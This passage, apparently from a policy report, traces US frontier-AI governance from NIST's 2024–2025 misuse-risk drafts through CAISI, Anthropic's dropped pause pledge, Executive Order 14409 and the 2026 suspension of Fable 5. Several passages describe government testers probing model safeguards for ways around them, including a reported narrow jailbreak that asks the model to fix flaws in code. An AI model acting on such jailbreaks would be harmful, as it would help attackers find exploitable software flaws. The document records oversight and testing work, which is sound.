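- app stores and other distribution platforms can apply safeguards of their own;
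- outside evaluators and auditors can help set standards for testing;
- academics can develop new safeguards and measurements;
- government agencies can study sensitive risks in classified settings and prosecute misuse;
- users and the public can report what they see.

The section formally answers the complaint about the supply chain, but it is only two pages long and mostly refers these actors to practices NIST had written for developers.

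NIST's second draft made the testing advice stricter in one respect and looser in another. In July 2024 NIST had recommended testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. In January 2025 it told developers to maximise the model's performance by adjusting prompts, adding software and training it further, and to test during training as well as afterwards. This makes it harder for a company to miss an ability through lack of effort. But NIST had also recommended in July that developers rely on outside red teams that were meaningfully independent of them, and in January it made independence one factor to consider when choosing a team.

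### What happened to thresholds and halting

In its July 2024 draft, NIST advised each company to set its own risk threshold for every threat profile. In the January 2025 draft, NIST instead advised companies to match the abilities they expect a model to have with the measures needed to control them. NIST still advised companies to consider their own "risk tolerances", but it dropped its citation of Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds.

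The second draft is closer to the developers' frameworks than the first. Anthropic's levels and Google DeepMind's thresholds both link an ability to a set of protections, and the GovAI researchers had recommended thresholds of that type. NIST may have taken the idea from either source, or from others among its more than 70 commenters, but it cites no source for it. The draft leaves out the defined ability that triggers the protections, which the companies' frameworks depend on.

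The second draft kept the halting rule in a weaker form. In the July draft, the rule was a separate practice: a company whose risk from theft exceeded its own limit was to adjust or halt development until the risk was managed and "within the organization's defined risk thresholds". NIST deleted that practice and moved the rule to the last of five security recommendations. Under the new wording, a company that learns of an increased risk of theft should "adjust or halt further development until the risk of unauthorized access is adequately managed".

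In the earlier worked example, the company had to act because the risk from theft was twice its limit. Under the January wording, it has no limit to exceed, and if its security has always been poor, it may never hear of an *increased* risk either. NIST kept its advice that companies develop a model that depends on secrecy only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. That advice would still apply, but the company decides what is sufficient.

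NIST softened two other passages in the same direction:

- In the July appendix on safeguards, the last resort was to change the development plan "or else not develop the model at all". In January it was "delaying the development of the model".
- In July a company that could not manage the risk of a release was to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it. NIST removed cancelling.

These changes fit SIIA's criticism of Objective 5, but dozens of others also commented, and NIST did not explain individual edits.

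Objective 7 also became somewhat weaker. SIIA had warned that companies might hold back models for fear of legal liability, and that publishing details of safeguards could help attackers. In July, NIST had told companies to share information with independent recipients who could publicly expose their failings. In the January version, it told them to share it with other developers and businesses in the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety". Business partners have less reason than independent recipients to publicise what they learn.

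### Which company citations survived

| Company source cited in July | What NIST cited it for | In January |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic | Listing threat profiles | Removed |
| Policies from the UK summit, Inflection's policy and an OpenAI safety update | Describing how a company monitors misuse | Removed |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 card and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Publishing test methods and results | Kept |
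| The September 2023 commitments | Publishing regular reports | Kept |

The second draft no longer names the companies as examples. Those mentions were the clearest sign in the July draft that NIST staff had used the companies' frameworks. The new draft still recommends listing threat profiles and describing how a company monitors misuse, so it borrows as much as before. The halting rule still has no citation.

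The only company framework left in the notes is Anthropic's, in an updated version from 2024. NIST cites it in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, when suggesting forecasts of how a model's performance may improve after release as people build better tools around it. NIST also advises companies to consider aligning their transparency reports with the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. This partly meets the GovAI researchers' request for harmonisation, though they had wanted NIST to recommend adopting a whole safety framework.

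Many of the new citations are to organizations that test models. In the cyber appendix, NIST cites METR's guidelines on capability elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) and testing software from METR and the UK AI Safety Institute. By January 2025 the government also had its own test results to cite. NIST uses the US AI Safety Institute's evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as evidence that models do better on DNA and protein questions when they have software tools.

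### The new appendices

Three appendices supply much of the technical guidance that SIIA had asked for. The first lists ways to measure a model, from plain question-and-answer tests to laboratory exercises, and ranks test tasks by how closely they resemble real misuse.

In its 16-page appendix on chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three illustrative kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money, a lone scientist with advanced training, and a person or small group with little expertise. A developer would ask which barriers the model lowers for each. Some barriers are technical, such as the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires. Others are operational, such as getting materials, or motivational, since a model can make a daunting project look manageable.

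To measure the effect, NIST favours uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. It recommends groups large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and several attempts for each participant, because people often improve a lot after their first failures. It also advises looking closely at the best performers, since a small average gain can hide a few people who became dangerous.

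Small developers have the cheaper option of comparing their model with a well-known one. If laboratory studies have found that the well-known model gives real help with making viruses, and the new model scores much lower on questions about laboratory problems, its developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. That inference is shaky, because the new model could still be dangerous even if it is less dangerous than the well-known one.

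NIST also sorts models' abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Checking users' identities and monitoring them may be enough for a model that helps review scientific literature. If the model helps troubleshoot laboratory work, the company might also verify that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with spreading a biological agent has almost no legitimate use, so NIST suggests restricting it tightly.

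The cyber appendix shows how a company might calculate marginal risk. It describes three ways a model could make cyberattacks worse, by letting attackers work faster, succeed more often, or become more numerous. NIST's example concerns speed. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can attempt more of them in the same period:

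1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

If a model increases attacks by 25%, its marginal risk is a quarter of the harm such attacks already cause. If those attacks cost victims a hypothetical $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The added harm could be lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if cheaper attacks attract new criminals. For rare disasters, NIST suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in their likelihood.

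In July NIST had pointed to companies' policies as examples of published threat profiles. The second draft's chemical and biological appendix instead proposes that federal agencies give developers suitable threat profiles, since the agencies know more about attackers and past incidents. The companies would contribute their knowledge of the models. If that had become normal practice, developers would have got their threat profiles from the government.

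The second draft has no equivalent appendix on sexual imagery or on a model's own conduct. NIST also removed "aid deception and obfuscation" from its list of dangers, which was the item on the July list closest to the order's concern about models that evade human control. NIST therefore did not meet MIRI's request.

### A second round under a new president

NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. On 20 January, five days after AISI released the draft, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. NIST had taken its definition of a dual-use foundation model from that order word for word, and the order was one of the three authorities it cited for writing the guidelines. The other two, the National AI Initiative Act and the October memorandum, were separate instruments, so the revocation did not by itself remove them.

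Commenters therefore had nearly eight weeks to suggest improvements to guidance that a previous president had ordered, without knowing whether the new one wanted it. Some of the revisions, such as the support for open models and the emphasis on national security, might have suited the new administration. In its announcement of the draft, NIST had also promised to "advance American leadership in artificial intelligence innovation". It updated the announcement page on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, and was still inviting comments.

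## Repeal, renaming and what was kept, January 2025 to March 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 items listed in Executive Order 14148, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). In his opening statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but gave no reason that concerned AI.

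Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

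Trump did not say which of Biden's provisions were the barriers. His complaint about ideology fits the civil rights passages in AGORA's copy of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), where Biden refused to tolerate AI that disadvantages people already denied equal opportunity. It does not fit the reporting duties in section 4.2, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the protection of model weights.

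Trump described Biden's Executive Order 14110 more harshly in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calling it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to reconcile with its reporting duties, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated applied to at most 15 companies. Trump also attributed its revocation to Executive Order 14179, although in that order he had described Biden's order as already revoked.

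### The reporting duties

Revocation did not undo what agencies had already done, so in Executive Order 14148 Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". In Executive Order 14179 he told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to find any action that was, or might be, an obstacle to American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

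Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports, but it was the mandatory survey Commerce sent in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act that bound the companies. Congress had not changed the Act, so Commerce could still require reports after it lost that instruction on 20 January 2025. It could in principle have sent a new survey immediately, as BIS does for other industries, but the new policy gave it good reason not to. A company with an unanswered question from the old survey could probably have got an exemption.

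Neither of Trump's orders dealt with the reports that companies had already filed. He did not tell Commerce to return or destroy them, and the Act's confidentiality rules would still have applied.

BIS proposed a permanent version of the scheme, with quarterly notices, in September 2024, but it never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in AGORA's copy, cites the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110 as the rule's legal basis. After the revocation, BIS could have dropped the order as an authority and finished the rule, or withdrawn the rule.

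By September 2025 Commerce had apparently neither issued nor withdrawn the reporting rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the bureau's spring agenda listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage". The same heading included the repeal of Biden's AI diffusion rule, an export control on advanced chips, so the listing does not show that Commerce was about to impose the reporting rule. The newsletter also did not mark the rule as new, so BIS had most likely carried it over from an earlier agenda without deciding what to do with it.

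A proposed rule has no legal force, so no company had to send a quarterly notice, and the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act could support permanent reporting about dangerous abilities remained unresolved. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the federal approach as focused largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations.

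The clearest borrowing in Executive Order 14110 was its list of red-teaming subjects, which lapsed when Trump revoked the order. The list drew on promises that companies made in July 2023, and those promises did not depend on the order. The companies had said they would keep them until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and Trump had just removed the nearest thing to such regulation. At least one company still kept a public account of its promises. Anthropic's page *Voluntary commitments* lists the testing centre, under the name it took in June 2025, among the outside bodies that have tested its models.

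The part of section 4.2 on foreign customers of cloud providers drew more on Trump's own policy than on any company's. It took several definitions from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. He left that order off his list of revocations, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In March 2025 he also wrote to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, remained in effect. Rules on cloud providers' foreign customers could therefore still rest on that emergency, although Trump had revoked Biden's instruction to write them.

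### The misuse guidance

NIST neither finished nor withdrew its guidance on misuse. In March 2026 NIST still offered the January 2025 text as a "Second Public Draft" on its web page *Guidelines* (2024), and still invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. It had last updated the page on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. The draft had the name of Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the front. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules, records nothing after comments closed on 15 March 2025. In November 2026 NIST's list of the centre's news included the release of the second draft but no final version.

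NIST still had the authority to finish the guidelines under the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that a president cannot revoke. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was reviewed separately, because Trump had told his national security adviser to examine every such memorandum from the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

The draft is hard to see as a barrier to innovation in the sense of Executive Order 14179, since no developer had to follow it. But the term in its title came from the revoked order. To finish the document, NIST would have had to write a new definition or keep quoting a repealed one, under an administration that had just called the revoked order a barrier. That may explain why a small unit in the middle of a change of name and leadership left the draft alone, though NIST gave no reason.

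Staff elsewhere in the agency went on using the draft. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government management, reported that NIST was planning "overlays" for securing AI systems. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST named four documents as the basis for the overlays, including "Draft NIST AI 800-1" and a supplement on secure software development for generative AI, which Biden had also ordered in October 2023. The overlays would most likely use the misuse draft's advice on protecting models from theft, an ordinary security subject. If so, a practice that the companies promised in July 2023 could still reach federal agencies and contractors, in a technical document that does not mention frontier risk.

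The centre also went on adding to the same numbered series:

- NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".
- NIST AI 800-3 concerns statistics. Its argument is that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model before they analyse a set of test results.
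- NIST AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and published research on how people monitor AI systems after release, and on what makes this difficult.

These three documents continue work on the misuse draft's fourth and sixth objectives, which were to measure the risk and to watch for misuse after release. The institute's own tests in late 2024 had already shown the need for better statistics. The misuse draft had also advised companies on how to respond to a bad result, up to halting development. That advice was the part of NIST's guidance that most resembled the developers' frameworks, and by March 2026 it had no successor in the series.

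### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

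As a complaint about the institute this was wide of the mark, because AISI had never regulated anyone.

The tasks the U.S. Department of Commerce set for CAISI are more informative than the quotation. The table lists them beside what AISI had done or described as its job.

| | AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines on reducing risk, and safety mechanisms, for the design, release and use of advanced AI | Guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
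| Agreements with developers | Access to major new models before and after release, with joint research on risks | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Subjects of testing | Biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, safeguards | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | None in its two published pre-release evaluations | Abilities and spread of foreign systems, backdoors, malign foreign influence |
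| Other governments | Joint testing with the UK institute | Guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |

CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing. Commerce kept the two borrowed practices that involve examining models: outside testing and attention to weapons and cyberattacks.

The word "demonstrable" is the most important change in the list. A tester can show in an afternoon that a model helps with a cyberattack, but the claim that a model might one day escape its developer's control is a forecast. The new wording seems designed to exclude forecasts, although "such as" leaves the centre some room. CAISI's tasks include covert behaviour by a model only in connection with adversaries' systems, as something a foreign developer might have planted. Executive Order 14110 had treated evasion of human control as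 a possible danger in any sufficiently capable model.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted more attention to the commercial potential of AI and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

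MacKenzie's reading has been more accurate about testing, but Carvao's fits the guidance, which no longer covers how developers should manage the risks of their models.

The Congressional Research Service later described the change as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. It used "safety" for work such as building human values into a system, and "security" for protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. That contrast exaggerates the change in NIST's work. The misuse drafts had never dealt with misaligned models, and the second had already moved towards national security before Trump took office, so they contained little "safety" in that sense to remove.

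Bodies outside Washington were also dropping "safety" from their names. By September 2025 the British institute, AISI's partner in the 2024 tests, had become the AI Security Institute. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Testing after the change of name

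Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the administration published it in July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* attributes CAISI's work with the two companies to this plan. According to NIST, Trump had told CAISI to work with leading American developers "to actively protect the private sector from AI security risks", including malicious hackers. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre also sought experts to help carry out the plan, offering federal jobs, guest researcher posts and joint projects with non-profits.

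The Action Plan gave the existing collaboration between government testers and AI developers a justification that suited the new administration. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes a year of voluntary collaboration with both governments' testers, which began within weeks of the memorandum the company signed under Biden. Initial consultations became an "ongoing partnership" in which government teams got access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development.

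The access went further than any publicly described in 2024. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers configurations of its systems that it did not offer the public, along with internal security information. The researchers also worked with early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) as they looked for ways around the protections. Testers who can see how a classifier scored a question can find its weaknesses much faster than testers who have only the finished product and must guess why it refused.

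Stein-Perlman suspected in 2024 that government testers were getting only the shallowest access. If Anthropic's account is right, they had deeper access a year later, at least for safeguards.

Anthropic also said that the findings had led it to change its defences. Here the influence ran in the other direction, from the government's testers to a developer's product, through private reports about particular weaknesses. NIST's published guidance seems not to have contributed.

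This evidence is limited because it comes from a company describing a relationship that reflects well on it. The AI Security Institute did welcome the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published that day, and said both described how government testers and companies find and repair weaknesses together. Neither government could have forced a company to repair a weakness, and outsiders could not see which weaknesses remained. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or cover every frontier company.

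In May 2026 CAISI said that it had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The practice of letting outsiders test a model before its release, which OpenAI had begun with GPT-4, had continued through a change of president, the repeal of the order that NIST had named as its basis, and the renegotiation.

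CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had no precedent in any company's policy. It published an evaluation of several leading DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2025 and evaluated another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the following April. In the Commerce statement, Lutnick's department had asked for assessments of adversaries' systems and of the state of international competition. Unlike with OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, but it could test the models only after their release. The 2024 tests were meant to help a developer improve its model, while these evaluations were for people deciding whether to use one and for officials who wanted to know how far behind China was.

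By the spring of 2026 the centre also had an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a federal platform called USAi. A developer could lose a sale because of a poor result there, whereas in 2024 a poor result had consequences only if the developer chose to act on it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

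NIST's draft remained unchanged while Anthropic, whose policy it most resembled on halting, revised its position. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It was a complete rewrite built around two new kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) both covered the change.

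The 2023 policy also had an escape clause, but only for an extreme emergency. The new condition is much easier to meet. Leading developers are often only months apart, and the pause might never apply to a company with rivals that close.

Anthropic had guarded against this kind of reasoning in 2023 by leaving rivals' language models out of its measure of marginal risk, whereas NIST counted them in both drafts. Anthropic's position in 2026 was therefore closer to NIST's than it had been when NIST was writing, though the two treat rivals differently. Under NIST's method, a rival's model reduces the risk a company must manage only if an attacker can get access to it. Anthropic's new policy can treat a rival being close behind as a reason to carry on, even if the risk is as high as ever. No evidence connects the two changes, and the reported motive was competition.

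In March 2026 NIST's website still carried a draft advising a developer to "adjust or halt further development" if it learned that the danger of theft had grown, with no exception for a company in a close race. The government's voluntary advice had become stricter on this point than the policy of the developer that first published such a rule. This probably had no effect, because no official was checking and the institute that wrote the draft had been renamed.

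Anthropic did not say it had given up the idea. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned with a public warning about the company's conduct, it defended its record by pointing to the same policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company described the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That can be true of a policy that no longer promises a pause. In 2023, though, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a fairly plain rule that it would not scale further without adequate safeguards. To apply the 2026 version, they would also have to know how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic believed itself to be.

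## Executive Order 14409 and wider testing agreements, April to September 2026

In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. Concern about the model's ability to find flaws on its own drove the restricted release, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

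Anthropic announced these abilities itself, and a count of flaws does not show how many of them an attacker could have used. Officials still took the claim seriously. MeriTalk reported that by early May Anthropic had confirmed it was discussing the model with them. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the release of Mythos and OpenAI's announcement of a similar system, GPT-5.5-Cyber, effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. The order that Trump signed in June names neither model, so the evidence for this is mostly timing. It is still convincing because the Commerce Department had told CAISI in 2025 to study "demonstrable risks", and a working attack on a web browser is clearly one.

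Shortly before the Mythos release, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

### Five developers instead of two

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that the two earlier agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The new terms reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

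The arrangement is the same as in 2024, but NIST disclosed more about how the testing works. Developers "frequently" give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that staff can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. In 2024 outsiders did not know whether testers would get such versions. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also considered what models could do without their trained refusals, though by 2026 evaluators took this approach for granted.

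The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they send regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes evaluations done after release, and NIST did not break it down, so it doesn't show how often the centre tested a model early enough for its findings to affect a launch. The centre had published reports on only a few of the evaluations.

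The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and the pre-clearance of new models. Axios called it a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The centre's new director, Chris Fall, had taken over from Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly been pushed out after four days. Burns would have been an obvious route for Anthropic's ideas to reach the centre, as Christiano had been in 2024, but he had little time to influence it.

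### The draft Trump would not sign

In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory. By May the scheme was voluntary, with up to 90 days of government access to a model, though some in the industry wanted 14 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a version with a shorter limit of 30 days. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found one other notable change: the White House would now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought that the document was otherwise practically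 the same and that Sacks had delayed the order without winning the larger argument.

The companies had some influence on the order, at least over its length, but that influence came through lobbying in the final weeks rather than from officials copying a safety policy.

### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer systems. In section 2, Trump told agencies to harden their own networks and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, check them and decide which to patch first. He also wanted agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. On this view, defenders need quick access to the same models that can break into systems.

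Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, leads because its director makes the determination. He consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). NIST is among the agencies consulted about building the test, but not about the determination.

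The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". For example, a company that finished a model in August and wanted to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October could ask the government whether the model qualified. If it did, the company could give officials access from 1 September, under terms that protected its secrets, and work with them to choose the banks and power companies. Those firms would get the model on 1 October and start looking for flaws in their own systems.

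The 30-day period ends when the partners get access. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage may last before public release, so the common summary that the government has 30 days before "release" is misleading. He also did not specify what should happen if officials dislike what they find in September. The company does not have to fix anything, and the officials do not have to tell it whether they think the model is safe.

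Section 3(c) addresses the fear that had held up the order by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement this way anyway, since he cited no statute that would allow it and Congress had not passed one. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. It leaves other laws unaffected, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

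The order left several details to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse. It also noted that, as with any voluntary scheme, major developers might not take part, the test might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

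### The two orders side by side

Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 as a barrier to innovation, and in the new order he again criticised his predecessor's constraints on developers. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless found that some of the new order's tasks resembled the old one's. The orders differ most in their frontier-model provisions.

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
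|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training (10^23 for biological models), until Commerce set its own conditions | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary for developers; no statute cited |
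| What the government receives | Descriptions of training and security, who holds the weights, results of red-teaming | Access to the model, for up to 30 days before trusted partners have it |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | "The Federal Government"; Treasury, NSA and CISA lead, and the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| What is published | The thresholds, but not the companies' reports | The order; the test and its threshold are classified |

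Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their models, while under Trump they can choose to let the government use them. Access is more useful to officials than a description because they can ask questions the company never thought of, but it is now voluntary, whereas Biden's order was mandatory.

The choice of trigger also changes which models come to the government's attention. A model trained very efficiently on 5 × 10^25 operations that turned out to be excellent at breaking into networks would have been below Biden's threshold but would probably be above Trump's. If a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with designing pathogens, its developer would have had to report it in 2024. In June 2026, the developer would have had no reason to raise it with anyone under the new order, although CAISI could still have tested it under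 a separate agreement.

Biden's trigger was easier to plan around because a developer could work out before training whether a model would cross 10^26 operations. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that under the new order developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold. Asking the government is the only reliable way to find out. Developers also cannot comment on the criteria, as they could on the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule in 2024.

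### Whose idea was a trigger based on ability?

The new trigger takes the same form as the capability thresholds that were central to developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both set such thresholds for cybersecurity, but the similarity alone does not show that the government borrowed the idea from them.

The order and the developers' frameworks differ in what follows a test. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would have stopped developing a model that still scored critical with its safeguards in place. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that did extremely well on the NSA's test would go to the government for up to 30 days and then to trusted partners. The order uses the developers' trigger without the commitments they had attached to it, so no test result requires a developer to add safeguards, improve its security or stop development. The thresholds in the companies'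 frameworks were also public, though vague, so anyone could dispute them.

The order does not mention any company policy, and the government had its own reasons to choose this trigger. The 2023 order had already defined dual-use models partly by their ability to find and exploit software flaws. NIST's July 2024 draft set no compute threshold, and the institutes' cyber tests that year used NSA staff. The Congressional Research Service compared the new category to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, which is another precedent that did not come from AI companies. The trigger may have come from any of these, and there is little evidence linking it to the companies' frameworks.

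There is stronger evidence that the order's provision on trusted partners came from a developer. Anthropic had been giving Mythos to selected organisations since April, and on the day Trump signed the order it announced that it would expand the group from roughly 50 to 200, according to Mondaq. Its staff were talking to officials about the model while the order was being written. In June Trump adopted the practice in outline, giving chosen organisations early access so that they could strengthen critical infrastructure, and gave the government a say in choosing them. Software companies have long released products to a few customers first, so officials could have thought of this without Anthropic. Still, this is probably the clearest case of the order borrowing from a developer. The source was a decision about one product, and nothing suggests that the practice came from a safety framework.

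The voluntary framework is the most likely to have borrowed from developers' safety policies, because Trump told the agencies to design it with the developers, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

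The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, which it described as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

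Anthropic made two arguments, the first about safeguards. Government testers, the British institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch and had not found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent narrow jailbreaks, and had planned to make them limited, expensive and easy to detect. It wrote that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The 2024 tests support this to some extent, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed on sale after the institutes had got round its safeguards. But Sonnet was much worse at hacking than Mythos, so a gap in its safeguards mattered less.

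Anthropic also made an argument about marginal risk, writing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything shown in the demonstration. It had refused to reason this way in its 2023 policy, but with its own product at stake, it used NIST's version of the baseline.

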